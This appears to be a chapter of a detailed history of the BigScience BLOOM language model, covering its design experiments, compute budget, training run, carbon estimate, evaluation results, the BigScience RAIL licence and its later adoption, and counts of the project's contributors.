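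To choose between them, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, trained six models on 168 billion tokens of web text. They tested the models "zero-shot", on tasks described in words without worked examples. Straight after training, the decoder-only model averaged 44.2 per cent on the larger of two sets of tests and the encoder-decoder averaged 39.9 per cent, compared with 32.9 per cent for guessing.

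The order reversed when the researchers trained the models further on a mixture of tasks written as instructions, and an encoder-decoder that had learned by filling gaps in text did best. The group still chose a decoder-only model for BLOOM, partly because Wang and colleagues had found that a developer could train a decoder-only model, then convert a copy to the gap-filling method, and get two useful models for about 1.3 times the compute of one.

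These experiments used 830,000 hours on Google's own AI chips rather than time on Jean Zay, and two of the eight authors worked for Google. The evidence for BLOOM's most basic design choice therefore came from a large technology company's hardware, although the organisers had founded the workshop to reduce researchers' dependence on such companies.

### The experiments on small models

Le Scao and colleagues then tested smaller choices one at a time. They trained most of their models on 112 billion tokens and evaluated them on 27 kinds of English test, on which guessing would have scored 33.3 per cent. The training text and the length of training varied between experiments, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

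| Choice | Average scores (per cent) | Used in BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Source of English text | The Pile 42.79, C4 42.77, OSCAR 41.72 | ROOTS, a mixture of sources |
| How to represent word order | ALiBi 43.70, learned 41.71, rotary 41.46, none 41.23 | ALiBi |
| Activation function | SwiGLU 42.95, GELU 42.79 | GELU |
| Extra normalisation step | Without 43.46, with 42.24 | With |
| Languages | English only 41.72, thirteen languages 38.55 | 46 languages |

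ALiBi was the clearest success. It lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them, whereas other methods add position information to the tokens themselves. With a penalty of 0.5 per token, the score drops by 1.5 for a word three tokens back and by 5 for a word ten tokens back, so nearby words tend to count for more. Different parts of the model use different penalties, so some can use information from further back than others.

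In the last three rows, BLOOM uses the option with the lower score. The activation function is a small calculation that the model repeats in every layer. The group preferred GELU because SwiGLU seemed to run more slowly, but later traced the slowdown to a layer size that didn't suit the GPUs. It recommended SwiGLU for future models.

The extra normalisation step rescales the numbers that represent each token before they enter the first layer. It reduced scores in the small experiments, but it had made a trial model with 104 billion parameters much more stable. An unstable run could have wasted weeks of supercomputer time. According to *BLOOM*, the step may have been unnecessary, because the final run used a safer number format than the trial.

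In the language experiment, the model trained on thirteen languages lost more than three points in English, the largest difference in the table. The group still kept the other languages, which were one of the workshop's purposes. Further tests gave it a reason to build a large model. Models with fewer than a billion parameters got worse at Malayalam, Odia and Telugu towards the end of training, while the largest test model kept improving in every language. The researchers thought the small models lacked the capacity for so many languages and lost what they had learned of the rarer ones.

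### How the group arrived at 176 billion parameters

The group worked backwards from the available computing time. It had the use of 52 nodes (server units) on Jean Zay for 18 weeks, each with eight A100 GPUs, and kept four nodes in reserve:

48 nodes × 8 GPUs × 18 weeks × 168 hours = 1,161,216 GPU hours

At an assumed 100 trillion useful operations per second for each GPU, this came to 4,838 petaflop-days, a petaflop-day being the work of a one-petaflop computer in a day. The group planned with 4,500 to leave a margin for breakdowns. It then used a standard approximation for the cost of training:

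C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With C fixed, a larger model has to be trained on less text. The group estimated from its own measurements that the budget could support a model of up to 392 billion parameters trained on only 165 billion tokens. But it wanted to use 300 to 400 billion tokens so that the model would get enough training in the rarer languages. For that many tokens, the formula gives 162 to 216 billion parameters. Le Scao and colleagues give the range as 160 to 200 billion.

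They timed 20 designs in roughly this range and shortlisted three. They rejected one because its attention components were unusually large. Of the other two, one had 178 billion parameters in 82 layers and the other had 176 billion in 70 layers. They chose the 70-layer design because it trained 3 per cent faster and, with fewer layers, would also respond faster in use.

The result was close to the size of GPT-3, which the founders had aimed for from the start. The calculation had left room for judgement at several points, so that aim may have influenced the result.

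While BLOOM was training, Hoffmann and colleagues published evidence that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their results implied that the best use of BLOOM's computing power was a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Le Scao and colleagues reply that they could hardly have followed this advice, because there was not enough good multilingual text. ROOTS had only about 341 billion tokens. BLOOM's developers responded by training the model on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which brought the total to 366 billion.

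### Tokenization

The tokenization group, under Benoît Sagot and Samson Tan, relied mainly on a measure called "fertility", the average number of tokens per word. If a tokenizer cuts Hindi words into many more pieces than English ones, Hindi text takes more computation to process and the model may learn the language less well.

The group wanted the tokenizer's fertility, the average number of tokens it uses per word, to be within 10 percentage points of that of a tokenizer made for each language alone. With a vocabulary of 250,680 tokens, it met this target in five of the six languages for which *BLOOM* gives results. It used 1.17 tokens per word in French, compared with 1.30 for the French-only tokenizer. Arabic missed the target, at 13 per cent worse. An early version of the tokenizer had stored entire web addresses as single tokens because the same pages appeared many times in its training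 text, so the group removed duplicate lines and trained the tokenizer again.

### The prompting group and BLOOMZ

The prompt engineering group, chaired by Victor Sanh of Hugging Face and Stephen Bach, wanted models to respond more reliably to prompts, the text users give a model to describe a task. A prompt might be a film review followed by "Is this opinion positive or negative?"

At a series of hackathons, participants used PromptSource, a tool developed for the purpose, to write more than 2,000 prompts for over 170 existing English datasets. The prompts turned tables of questions and answers into instructions that a model could learn to follow. Researchers in the workshop then trained T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, on part of this collection. T0 did better on new tasks than models about ten times larger that had not had such training.

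After BLOOM's main training, participants used the same method to make BLOOMZ. They extended the prompt collection to 83 datasets in 46 languages and trained BLOOM on it for up to 13 billion tokens, although most of the benefit came within the first 1 to 6 billion. BLOOM had scored close to chance when asked, without examples, whether one sentence follows from another or which ending fits a story. *BLOOM* reports that BLOOMZ did significantly better on these tests but slightly worse at programming, which the paper attributes to a shortage of code-writing exercises in the new data.

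The prompting group was one of thirty, but its work was more important to the finished product than that suggests. BLOOM by itself was good at continuing text, but most people want a model to do what they ask.

### Who had access and who ran the training

In its list of working groups, BigScience warned volunteers that joining the engineering group would not give them direct access to the Jean Zay supercomputer, because of "additional (quite strong) national restrictions". Members without an account on Jean Zay could discuss the training but could not start it.

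*BLOOM* credits 28 people with engineering. Five of them are also among the project's 35 major contributors: Bekman, Le Scao, Wang, Niklas Muennighoff and Olatunji Ruwase. The first four worked at Hugging Face. The engineering list also includes Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS and Stéphane Requena of GENCI, who had helped start the project. Le Scao and colleagues thank the IDRIS team for its responsive support and single out Rémi Lacroix.

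Nvidia and Microsoft supplied much of the software. The training program, Megatron-DeepSpeed, combined Nvidia's Megatron-LM with Microsoft's DeepSpeed, and the engineering credits include several of their creators. Mohammad Shoeybi and Deepak Narayanan were lead authors on papers about Megatron-LM, and Jeff Rasley and Samyam Rajbhandari were lead authors on papers about DeepSpeed and its memory-saving method.

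The credits are organised by subject, so they don't show who started the run or restarted it at night. Most likely, IDRIS kept the machine working and a few Hugging Face engineers looked after the training program, with help from the software's developers. Running the training was the least open part of BigScience, and the restrictions on access would have made it hard to organise any other way.

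### The training run

BLOOM was too large for one GPU. At two bytes per parameter, the model alone takes up about 352 gigabytes, and each A100 GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory. The program therefore put different layers on different GPUs, split individual layers between GPUs, and ran several copies of the model on different portions of text, synchronising the copies after every step.

In earlier trials on Jean Zay's older V100 processors, the 104-billion-parameter test model's error had jumped suddenly and not recovered. Going back to a saved copy usually only postponed the problem. The engineers suspected the number format, float16, which can't represent very large values. The A100s could use bfloat16, which is less precise but has a much wider range, and switching to it solved the problem.

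The final run was comparatively smooth. One or two GPUs failed in an average week. The system switched to a spare node and continued from the last saved copy, which was made every three hours, so a failure could erase at most three hours of training. A bug that froze data loading and a shortage of disk space caused longer stops of five to ten hours. The model's error jumped only once, and the model quickly recovered. According to *BLOOM*, the run needed less human intervention than comparable projects, including Meta's OPT, a model of almost the same size.

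The run consumed 1,082,990 GPU hours, or 93 per cent of the planned maximum:

1,082,990 GPU hours ÷ 384 GPUs ≈ 2,820 hours ≈ 117.5 days

This is nearly four months, whereas the paper gives "about 3.5 months". The difference is probably loose rounding. If the total included the 32 reserve GPUs, that would explain the lower figure, but the original budget left them out. BigScience released the model in July 2022, so a run of 117.5 days must have started by early April.

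Training a model with 176 billion parameters on 366 billion tokens takes about 3.9 × 10²³ operations by the formula above. This works out to 99 trillion operations per second for each GPU over the hours used, almost exactly the 100 trillion the group had assumed in its plan.

The final run used 22 per cent as many hours as the five million the founders had requested, but the hours are not equivalent, because the founders applied before Jean Zay had the A100s, which do more work in an hour than the V100s. Beyond the final run, the project also used a great deal of computing time on trials, smaller models and evaluation.

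### The carbon estimate

*BLOOM* estimates the emissions from training at about 81 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The method follows life cycle assessment, which tries to count a product's emissions from manufacture onwards. The estimate has three parts:

| Source | Tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture of the equipment | 11 | 14% |
| Electricity used for the training itself | 25 | 30% |
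| Idle consumption of the equipment and computing cluster | 45 | 55% |

Training BLOOM used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity from a supply that emitted 57 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, which gives 24.7 tonnes. OPT used less electricity, 324 megawatt-hours, but emitted 70 tonnes because its supply was about four times as carbon-intensive. On OPT's supply, BLOOM would have emitted about 100 tonnes. BLOOM's emissions were therefore lower mostly because it used French nuclear power, and anything the participants did made little difference.

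Comparing BLOOM's 81 tonnes with other models' published figures would be misleading, because developers usually report only the emissions from the electricity used in training. The 81 tonnes also leave out the rest of the project. The final training caused only about 37 per cent of the emissions from BigScience's computing on Jean Zay, and intermediate models, evaluation and other work caused the rest. The carbon footprint group also measured the finished model running on 16 rented GPUs in the United States, and found that it emitted about 20 kilograms a day. At that rate, it would take almost three and a half years to match the 25 tonnes from the training electricity.

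### How well BLOOM performed

BLOOM's developers mainly compared it with other models from 2022. They used prompts that nobody had tested on a model, because a new user would not know which wording worked best. This makes the results more realistic, but probably lower than those of developers who had refined their prompts.

On a set of English comprehension tasks, BLOOM generally did worse than OPT when given no examples, but as well or better when given one. All the comparable models scored close to chance on most of these tasks. The *BLOOM* paper suggests that training in many languages had not limited the model's English. This is hard to reconcile with the small experiments, in which multilingual training clearly did limit English performance, or with HELM, an independent comparison of many models on English tasks. On HELM, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 but less accurate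 than OPT and several newer models. It was one of the best on HELM's measure of fairness and produced slightly more toxic text than average.

The translation results showed both the benefits and limits of the multilingual data. The table compares BLOOM, given one example, with M2M-100, a specialised translation model. The scores measure overlap with human translations, and higher is better.

| Direction | BLOOM | M2M-100 |
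|---|---|---|
| French to English | 45.6 | 37.2 |
| Swahili to English | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| English to Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| Yoruba to English | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Swahili to Yoruba | 1.3 | 1.3 |

These are good results for a model not trained specifically to translate, though this version of M2M-100 has only 615 million parameters, less than 1 per cent of BLOOM's. BLOOM could also translate Galician, which is not in ROOTS, apparently because Galician resembles Portuguese. Without an example, BLOOM often answered in the wrong language or kept writing after finishing the translation.

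The developers attribute the poor Yoruba results to the language's under-representation in training. This is surely right, but the paper's figure of fewer than 50,000 tokens each for Swahili and Yoruba must be wrong, since ROOTS contains 236 megabytes of Swahili and 90 megabytes of Yoruba. In a separate test of grammatical knowledge, BLOOM did worse than random guessing in Yoruba. Surprisingly, a version of BLOOM with only 1.7 billion parameters did as well as the full model or better in most languages on the same test.

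BLOOM summarised text better than OPT across the languages tested. It solved 15.5 per cent of a standard set of programming problems at the first attempt, about the same as GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter Codex, which had extra training on code, solved 28.8 per cent.

In a test for stereotypes in English and French, the model showed almost no overall preference for stereotyped sentences over others. The developers warn that the test covered only two languages and a limited range of situations, so it can't establish that the model was unbiased.

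### The release

BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022 under a licence that restricted its use. Members of several working groups had written the model card together, discussing each section live before dividing up the work.

The project also released five smaller versions, with between 559 million and 7.1 billion parameters. These were more practical for many researchers. Anyone could download the full model, but loading it in its original format took at least five GPUs of the kind used to train it.

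## 2022 to 2026: the responsible AI licence and its influence

BLOOM came with a licence dated 19 May 2022, about two months before the release. It lets anyone use, change and sell the model, but forbids thirteen kinds of use. This settled the question, left open in 2021, of who should have access.

### The model-sharing group and the RAIL Initiative

The working group on sharing the model and dataset had to prepare a policy and an ethical framework for the release, and tools to make the model easy to use. Its chairs were Thomas Wolf, Valentin Danchev, Danish Contractor and Aaron Gokaslan. BigScience lists 30 members of the group, including all four chairs of the Legal and Ethical Scholarship group. Contractor and Gokaslan also belonged to the legal group, so it is hard to tell the two groups' contributions apart.

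Contractor had been working on the idea before BLOOM existed. He was a researcher at IBM in India and a member of the RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group founded in 2019 whose steering committee includes AI researchers and intellectual-property lawyers, according to the Critical Science Reading Group's *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025). In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), Contractor, McDuff and six colleagues argued that developers should write limits on use into the licences for their models, an approach they called behavioural-use licensing. They presented the paper at a conference in June 2022, just after the date on BLOOM's licence, but an earlier version dates from 2020.

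They argued that the other ways of preventing misuse were inadequate. Ethical guidelines were not enforceable, and legislation was slow. Developers who feared misuse could withhold a model or offer it only through their own servers, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. With a licence, they could publish the model and still sue people who misused it for breach of contract or infringement of intellectual property.

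Contractor and his co-authors also showed how to write the clauses, one way being to start from a model's known weaknesses. According to IBM's documentation, for example, one weather model had been trained on data from the north-eastern United States and forecast badly elsewhere, so they drafted a clause forbidding its use outside that region. The drafters of BLOOM's licence similarly based some of its restrictions on the model cards.

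The licence does not name its authors. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, Jernite, posting as yjernite, described it as the product of several conversations between many participants. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* says that "we co-developed" the licence as part of BigScience. Contractor, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Jenny Lee and Daniel McDuff wrote that article, and all but Muñoz Ferrandis had also worked on the original proposal. These four are the most likely drafters, although "we" could mean the whole RAIL Initiative.

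### What RAIL and OpenRAIL-M mean

A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes on the licensed material, or something made from it, to forbid at least those uses. "Open" in a licence's name means that people may otherwise use, modify and distribute the material freely, including for profit. The letter at the end of the name shows what the licence covers: M for a model, A for an application, S for source code and D for data.

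BLOOM's licence is an OpenRAIL-M by these rules, and the Critical Science Reading Group calls it the first such licence. Its official name is "BigScience RAIL License v1.0". On 18 August 2022 BigScience (2022) issued a general version for other models under the name OpenRAIL-M. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* presents the two as almost identical, apart from changes to suit other kinds of model, such as image generators.

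### The rights and the restrictions

ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licences, has the full text under *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*. The contributors grant users a free, worldwide and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, adapt and distribute BLOOM. They also license any of their patents that the model relies on, but users lose this patent licence if they sue someone for patent infringement over the model. The restrictions don't apply to the accompanying code, and the licence doesn't cover the ROOTS texts.

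The terms also apply to "derivatives", which the drafters defined broadly. A fine-tuned copy of BLOOM, meaning one trained further for a particular purpose, is a derivative. A separate model also counts if its developer trained it on text generated by BLOOM to make it perform similarly.

Users own what they produce with BLOOM as far as BigScience is concerned, since it claims no rights in the output. They are accountable for it, however, and must not use it in a way that breaks the licence. The forbidden uses are:

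| Clause | Forbidden use |
|---|---|
| a | Anything that breaks an applicable law or regulation |
| b | Exploiting or harming minors, or trying to |
| c | Generating or spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others |
| d | Generating or spreading personal information that can be used to harm someone |
| e | Generating or spreading content without a clear statement that a machine wrote it |
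| f | Defaming, disparaging or otherwise harassing others |
| g | Impersonating others, or trying to |
| h | Fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, or that create or change a binding obligation |
| i | Discriminating against or harming people because of their social behaviour or personality, on purpose or in effect |
| j | Exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, such as those of age, to distort a member's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm |
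| k | Discriminating against people because of legally protected characteristics, on purpose or in effect |
| l | Giving medical advice or interpreting medical results |
| m | Generating or spreading information for use in the justice system, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, such as predictions that someone will commit a crime |

The clauses differ in how much the user's intent matters. A false statement breaks clause (c) only if the user means to harm someone. An employer who sorts job applications with BLOOM can breach clause (k) without intending to discriminate. Clauses (e), (l) and (m) apply even to well-meaning users. Read literally, clause (m) would stop a charity from using BLOOM to draft a refugee's asylum application, though the drafters were surely not worried about that use.

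The licence has no clause on weapons, so it would allow a legal military use unless another of its restrictions prohibited it. Some later licences restrict military uses.

### A medical chatbot as an example

A company in Lyon makes a chatbot for clinics by fine-tuning BLOOM on hospital leaflets and transcripts of patients' questions. It then publishes the model online for others to use.

The licence lists fine-tuning among the permitted uses, and the company may charge clinics for the service. The chatbot can book appointments or tell patients where to park, as long as it makes clear that a machine is writing. But it must not tell a woman with chest pain what might be wrong with her or explain her blood test results, even under a doctor's supervision, because clause (l) has no exceptions. Some cases are harder to classify. For instance, a leaflet on diabetes contains medical advice, so a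 chatbot that only summarises it may be in breach.

When it publishes the model, the company must:

- include the use restrictions as an enforceable term in its own licence or contract
- tell recipients that the restrictions apply
- give them a copy of the BigScience licence
- mark the files it has changed
- keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices.

It may add terms of its own, but it can't release the model under Apache 2.0 alone, because that would remove the restrictions. The same duties apply if it keeps the files private and lets clinics use the model over the internet, since the licence treats hosted access as distribution. Its customers must follow the restrictions too. A start-up in Montreal that downloads the model and turns it into a diagnostic tool is in breach, even though it never dealt with BigScience.

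### Whether BLOOM is open source

BLOOM's licence is not open source by the usual definition. The Open Source Definition, which the software community has used since the 1990s, forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, so a licence that lets a bookshop use a program but not a police force doesn't qualify. Contractor and his co-authors accept that even an older licence for the data format JSON, whose only restriction was that people use the software "for Good, not Evil", breaks the definition. ScanCode LicenseDB lists BLOOM's licence as "Proprietary Free".

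The objection also concerns the restrictions themselves. The Critical Science Reading Group summarises the case made by Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, against limits on what people may do with programs. He argues that a ban on illegal uses adds nothing to the law, that governments and companies with powerful lobbies will ignore a ban on harmful but legal uses, and that people disagree about what is harmful. The first point applies to clause (a) and to much of some other clauses. The second is more serious, because it implies that the restrictions would mostly burden people who would have done little damage anyway.

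Supporters reply that without such licences, some models would not be released at all. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, interviewed four people who had released AI projects under responsible AI licences. The interviewees said they wanted to share their work but worried about how it might be used, and they found existing open-source licences a poor fit for AI. Four interviews with people who had already chosen such a licence can't show how common this view is, but it is consistent with BigScience's own hesitation over access in 2021.

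A developer may also be unable to combine GPL code with something under a RAIL, because the GPL doesn't let people add restrictions. A project can't solve this by releasing a model under Apache 2.0 with a separate list of forbidden uses. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), the rights Apache 2.0 grants are too broad and unconditional to allow such limits. BigScience avoided that conflict by writing new terms for the model.

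The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, has since published a definition of open-source AI. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, describe it as partly a response to the spread of licences with use restrictions. The definition retains the freedom to use a system for any purpose, so BLOOM, whose licence restricts use, does not qualify. BLOOM can reasonably be called "open" in the sense that anyone can download, study and adapt it, but it is not "open source".

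### Vague terms

Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, was unconvinced by the general version of the licence. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), he asked whether AI developers wanted to fight abuse or "just not feel bad about enabling it".

The licence's wording leaves some cases unclear. Clause (f) forbids users to "disparage" others, which could cover a harsh restaurant review. Clause (e) applies "in any context", so a novelist who used BLOOM for a paragraph of dialogue would apparently have to tell her readers. The drafters almost certainly didn't want to forbid either, but a company's lawyers have to go by the wording.

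In the feedback thread that Jernite had opened, one researcher raised a more serious problem with clause (e), which was meant to prevent deception. He worked on hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text, which could help people under authoritarian governments get around censorship. The technique only works if the censor notices nothing odd about the text, so a label saying that a machine wrote it would defeat the purpose. BigScience's account thanked him and promised to discuss the matter with other members, but no decision appears in the thread.

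The RAIL Initiative responded to such problems with what McDuff and colleagues call "standardized customization". Developers would choose from a common set of clauses, so users would keep meeting the same wording, but a robotics project could still add a clause about injuries. Standard wording makes a licence quicker to read, though people still have to interpret terms such as "disparage". The licence generator, put online in March 2024, has ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. It produced 308 licences in fourteen months, not counting obvious tests. The most popular type limited the material to research, which is much less open than BLOOM's licence.

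### Who could enforce the licence

The licence is between the user and "the participants of BigScience". That description is awkward to use in court, because more than 1,200 people had registered and the workshop had no legal entity that could sue for them. Contractor and his co-authors had warned that owners who rely on a licence must be ready to go to court or arbitration.

Hugging Face is the obvious candidate to enforce the licence. The licence defines the licensor to include those who have rights in the model "and/or" distribute it, and Hugging Face hosts BLOOM on its website. The company could argue that this gives it standing, but a defendant could reply that hosting a file doesn't make someone its owner. Individual contributors, or their employers, might also claim a share of the rights.

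The licence may have no copyright to enforce in the model's weights. A copyright licence has force because copying a protected work without permission is illegal. American copyright protects human authorship, but a training program sets a model's weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights are probably functional products without copyright protection, and that AI companies may therefore be unable to bring infringement claims over their terms of use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* also considers copyright in weights unlikely, but notes that there is no settled precedent.

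BigScience could still rely on contract law, but a contract normally binds only those who have agreed to it. In the example above, the Lyon company knew the terms when it downloaded BLOOM. The start-up in Montreal might have got the model from a third site that had left out the licence, and could say that it never accepted the terms. The duty to pass on the restrictions is meant to prevent this, but it only works if everyone in the chain complies.

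Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the breach. BigScience reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it has no technical means of stopping someone who has downloaded the weights from using BLOOM for any of the thirteen prohibited purposes. Code scanners can detect a RAIL-licensed model in a project, but they are much less useful for finding out what the project does with it. In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". They suggest ways of tracing a model or its output, and places where the public could report violations.

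There is no well-documented case of anyone enforcing BLOOM's licence. This is weak evidence of how often people have broken it, since most violations would go unnoticed and a licensor could settle the others with a private letter.

In practice, Hugging Face's best remedy is probably to remove a model from its website. The Critical Science Reading Group recommends asking the platform to act before going to court. Hugging Face, which coordinated the BLOOM project, is also the platform that hosts many of the models made from BLOOM. It could remove a model without proving that it owned any copyright, but it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

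The licence may still deter some users. Contractor and his co-authors point out that large organisations have lawyers check the terms of any software they use, and tend to obey those terms to avoid being sued. A hospital group would probably notice clause (l) and choose another model, but someone running a fraud from a rented server would not read the licence. The deterrent is therefore strongest for organisations that already have other reasons to be careful.

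### Adoption by other models

The licence had its greatest influence through Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022. Its developers used a version called CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, then CreativeML Open RAIL++-M, dated 24 November 2022, for the second generation. The later version is so closely connected with BLOOM that ScanCode LicenseDB lists it as the *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License*.

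Stable Diffusion was so important to the licence's spread because people made thousands of variants of the model, for instance to imitate a particular style of drawing. Each variant was supposed to keep the licence's restrictions, whatever its maker thought about responsible AI.

BigCode, a successor project to BigScience that built models for writing code, also adapted the licence. The *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, as listed in ScanCode LicenseDB, lets users share commercial versions of the model without paying royalties. BigCode's licences also restrict generating malware, an obvious danger with a code model. BLOOM's licence had not mentioned malware by name.

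Meta's Llama 2 and the Falcon models came with use restrictions that overlap with BLOOM's. But Llama 2's licence is not an OpenRAIL, because Meta also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence. It's uncertain how much of the overlap is due to BigScience. Any company's lawyers would think to ban harassment, fraud and harming children, and online services had similar terms of use long before BLOOM.

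In their 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licences and sorted them into 22 types. Nearly all the licences had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some covered medicine or the military. Their standard medical clause is more lenient than BLOOM's because it exempts accredited systems and use under professional supervision, and it would have allowed the Lyon company to build its chatbot.

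PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, takes a position close to BigScience's. It prefers very open models whose licences still forbid unethical uses.

### RAIL licences since 2022

McDuff and colleagues counted licences on Hugging Face. RAILs made up 1 per cent of licensed repositories in September 2022, 10 per cent in January 2023 and 24 per cent in January 2024, when they were the second most common type after Apache. They ranked only fourth by downloads, which suggests that many of the repositories were little-used variants. McDuff's colleagues on the study included Contractor, Gokaslan, Jernite and Muñoz Ferrandis, who had helped to create the licences, though anyone could repeat the count from Hugging Face's public data.

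The share of models under RAILs then fell by half. In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models, almost 650,000 of which had a licence. RAILs accounted for 12.1 per cent and open-source licences for 61.5 per cent. These percentages evidently refer to the licensed models, because the Critical Science Reading Group found 77,022 models under OpenRAIL licences on 12 June 2025, about 12 per cent of 650,000.

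The next table compares the group's figures with those for January 2024. The Apache and MIT numbers for that month are calculated from percentages.

| Licence | January 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | about 66,400 | 288,171 | 4.3 times |
| MIT | about 30,500 | 105,358 | 3.5 times |
| RAIL | 41,700 | 77,022 | 1.8 times |

Developers therefore still chose or inherited RAILs, but they chose permissive licences much more often. Much of the growth in 2022 and 2023 probably came from Stable Diffusion, since image generation was the most common use of RAIL-licensed models. Later, several popular families of language models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi, came with open-source licences that developers could also use for fine-tuned versions. McDuff and colleagues describe "increasing adoption" in 2025, which is true of the number of RAIL-licensed models but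 not of their share.

In June 2025, BLOOM's own licence covered only 1,785 models, while 28,613 used the first Stable Diffusion licence. Almost half of the total, 37,240, had only the general label "OpenRAIL", so users couldn't tell from the label which licence text applied or exactly what it forbade.

### How restrictions disappear

Other researchers have studied whether people pass the restrictions on. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licences from 1.6 million models into 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application, developers removed restrictive clauses by putting the result under permissive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports a similar drift from commercial and restrictive licences towards permissive ones when people make variants of models.

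Jewitt and colleagues call this systemic non-compliance, which may be too harsh in some cases. Developers can license their own application code under MIT while the model inside it stays under a RAIL, and BigScience itself used different licences for its code and its model. But even where nobody has broken the rules, a user who sees only the MIT label will reasonably assume that there are no restrictions.

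Carelessness probably explains more of this than bad faith. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined software built on language models, using projects collected from February 2025. They found at least one licence conflict in 52 per cent of the chains linking software, models and datasets, and no licence on 35.4 per cent of the individual items. They reported 60 conflicts to the developers, who confirmed 11 and had fixed eight of those by the time the paper was written. Six of the confirmed cases involved licences written for AI, including OpenRAIL++. The researchers owned none of the models and could not have sued, so the developers made these corrections voluntarily.

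## Who did the work: volunteers, paid staff and the lessons the organisers drew

BLOOM's licence is an agreement with "the participants of BigScience", and most accounts put their number at a thousand or more. Pistilli and colleagues report over 1,000 volunteer researchers, and GENCI reports over 1,200 researchers from universities and companies. These figures are for people who signed up, and far fewer contributed to the dataset, the model or anything else the project released.

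### From 1,200 registrations to 365 contributors

The shares below are rounded, and slightly too high because the exact number of registrations is unknown.

| Group | People | Share of those registered |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | over 1,200 | 100% |
| Named as authors in the first version of *BLOOM* | about 390 | 33% |
| Made a traceable contribution | 365 | 30% |
| Traceable contributors with a known country of residence | 308 | 26% |
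| Named as major contributors | 35 | 3% |
| Answered the closing survey | 24 | 2% |

Registration gave people access to the project's communication channels. The 1,200 figure includes everyone who registered, even anyone who only read the newsletter for a month. Most of them can probably be called researchers, given BigScience's restrictions on who could join.

Akiki and colleagues reached the figure of 365 by counting people who had "directly contributed" to something the project released, in a way they could trace. They don't explain how they traced contributions, but presumably they looked for names on papers, changes to code on GitHub and entries in shared documents. This method would count someone who wrote three prompts at a hackathon, and give them the same weight as an engineer who worked on BLOOM for a year. It could miss someone who talked a group out of a bad plan on Slack, or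 who spent a month on an experiment that the group then abandoned.

The author list in the first version of *BLOOM*, from November 2022, allows a rough check on the figure of 365. It has about 390 names, counting each person once. About 80 of them appear only under "Applications", the category for groups such as those working on biomedical and historical texts. The other 310 or so worked on the model, its data, its evaluation, its social effects or the organisation of the project.

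At least six of the 65 chairs listed in 2021 are not among the authors: Karën Fort, Dieuwke Hupkes, Filip Ginter, Nils Reimers, and the two chairs of the mathematics group, Jelle Piepenbrock and Bartosz Piotrowski. Some may have left early or done little. Others may have organised work that different people finished, a contribution that is easy to miss.

### How many countries

The organisers mapped 308 of the 365 contributors to 38 countries of residence, so the figure of 38 countries covers about a quarter of the 1,200 people who registered. GENCI applies it to all 1,200. *BLOOM* gives the figure right after describing both the registered participants and the smaller group of contributors, so it is unclear which group the figure covers.

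The list of countries that Akiki and colleagues print is also too short. It has 29 names, including Hong Kong and Puerto Rico, so at least nine of the 38 countries are missing. Among them are the United States, where the largest group lived, and the United Kingdom. The caption of the accompanying map also gives 38, so the error is probably in the list rather than the total.

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) gives much higher figures of over 1,000 contributors from 66 nations and 250 organisations. These figures come from its review of earlier work, not from its own interviews. They would be compatible with the organisers' count if the 66 nations were those of everyone who registered, though "contributors" would then be the wrong word. The ethical charter, written when the community had more than 900 researchers, mentions 50 countries,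 so a total in the sixties is plausible for a larger membership.

### Volunteers with employers

BigScience paid nobody, but many participants could count the project as part of a paid job. According to the acknowledgements in *BLOOM*, the French national research agency funded the contributions of Benoît Sagot, Rachel Bawden, Roman Castagné and Thomas Wang through Sagot's and Bawden's research chairs at the PRAIRIE institute. The agency also supported Aurélie Névéol through a separate grant, and the Dutch Research Council funded Oskar van der Wal's work. The paper on BLOOM's architecture also lists Wang as a Hugging Face researcher, which shows how hard it is to sort participants into company staff, public researchers and volunteers.

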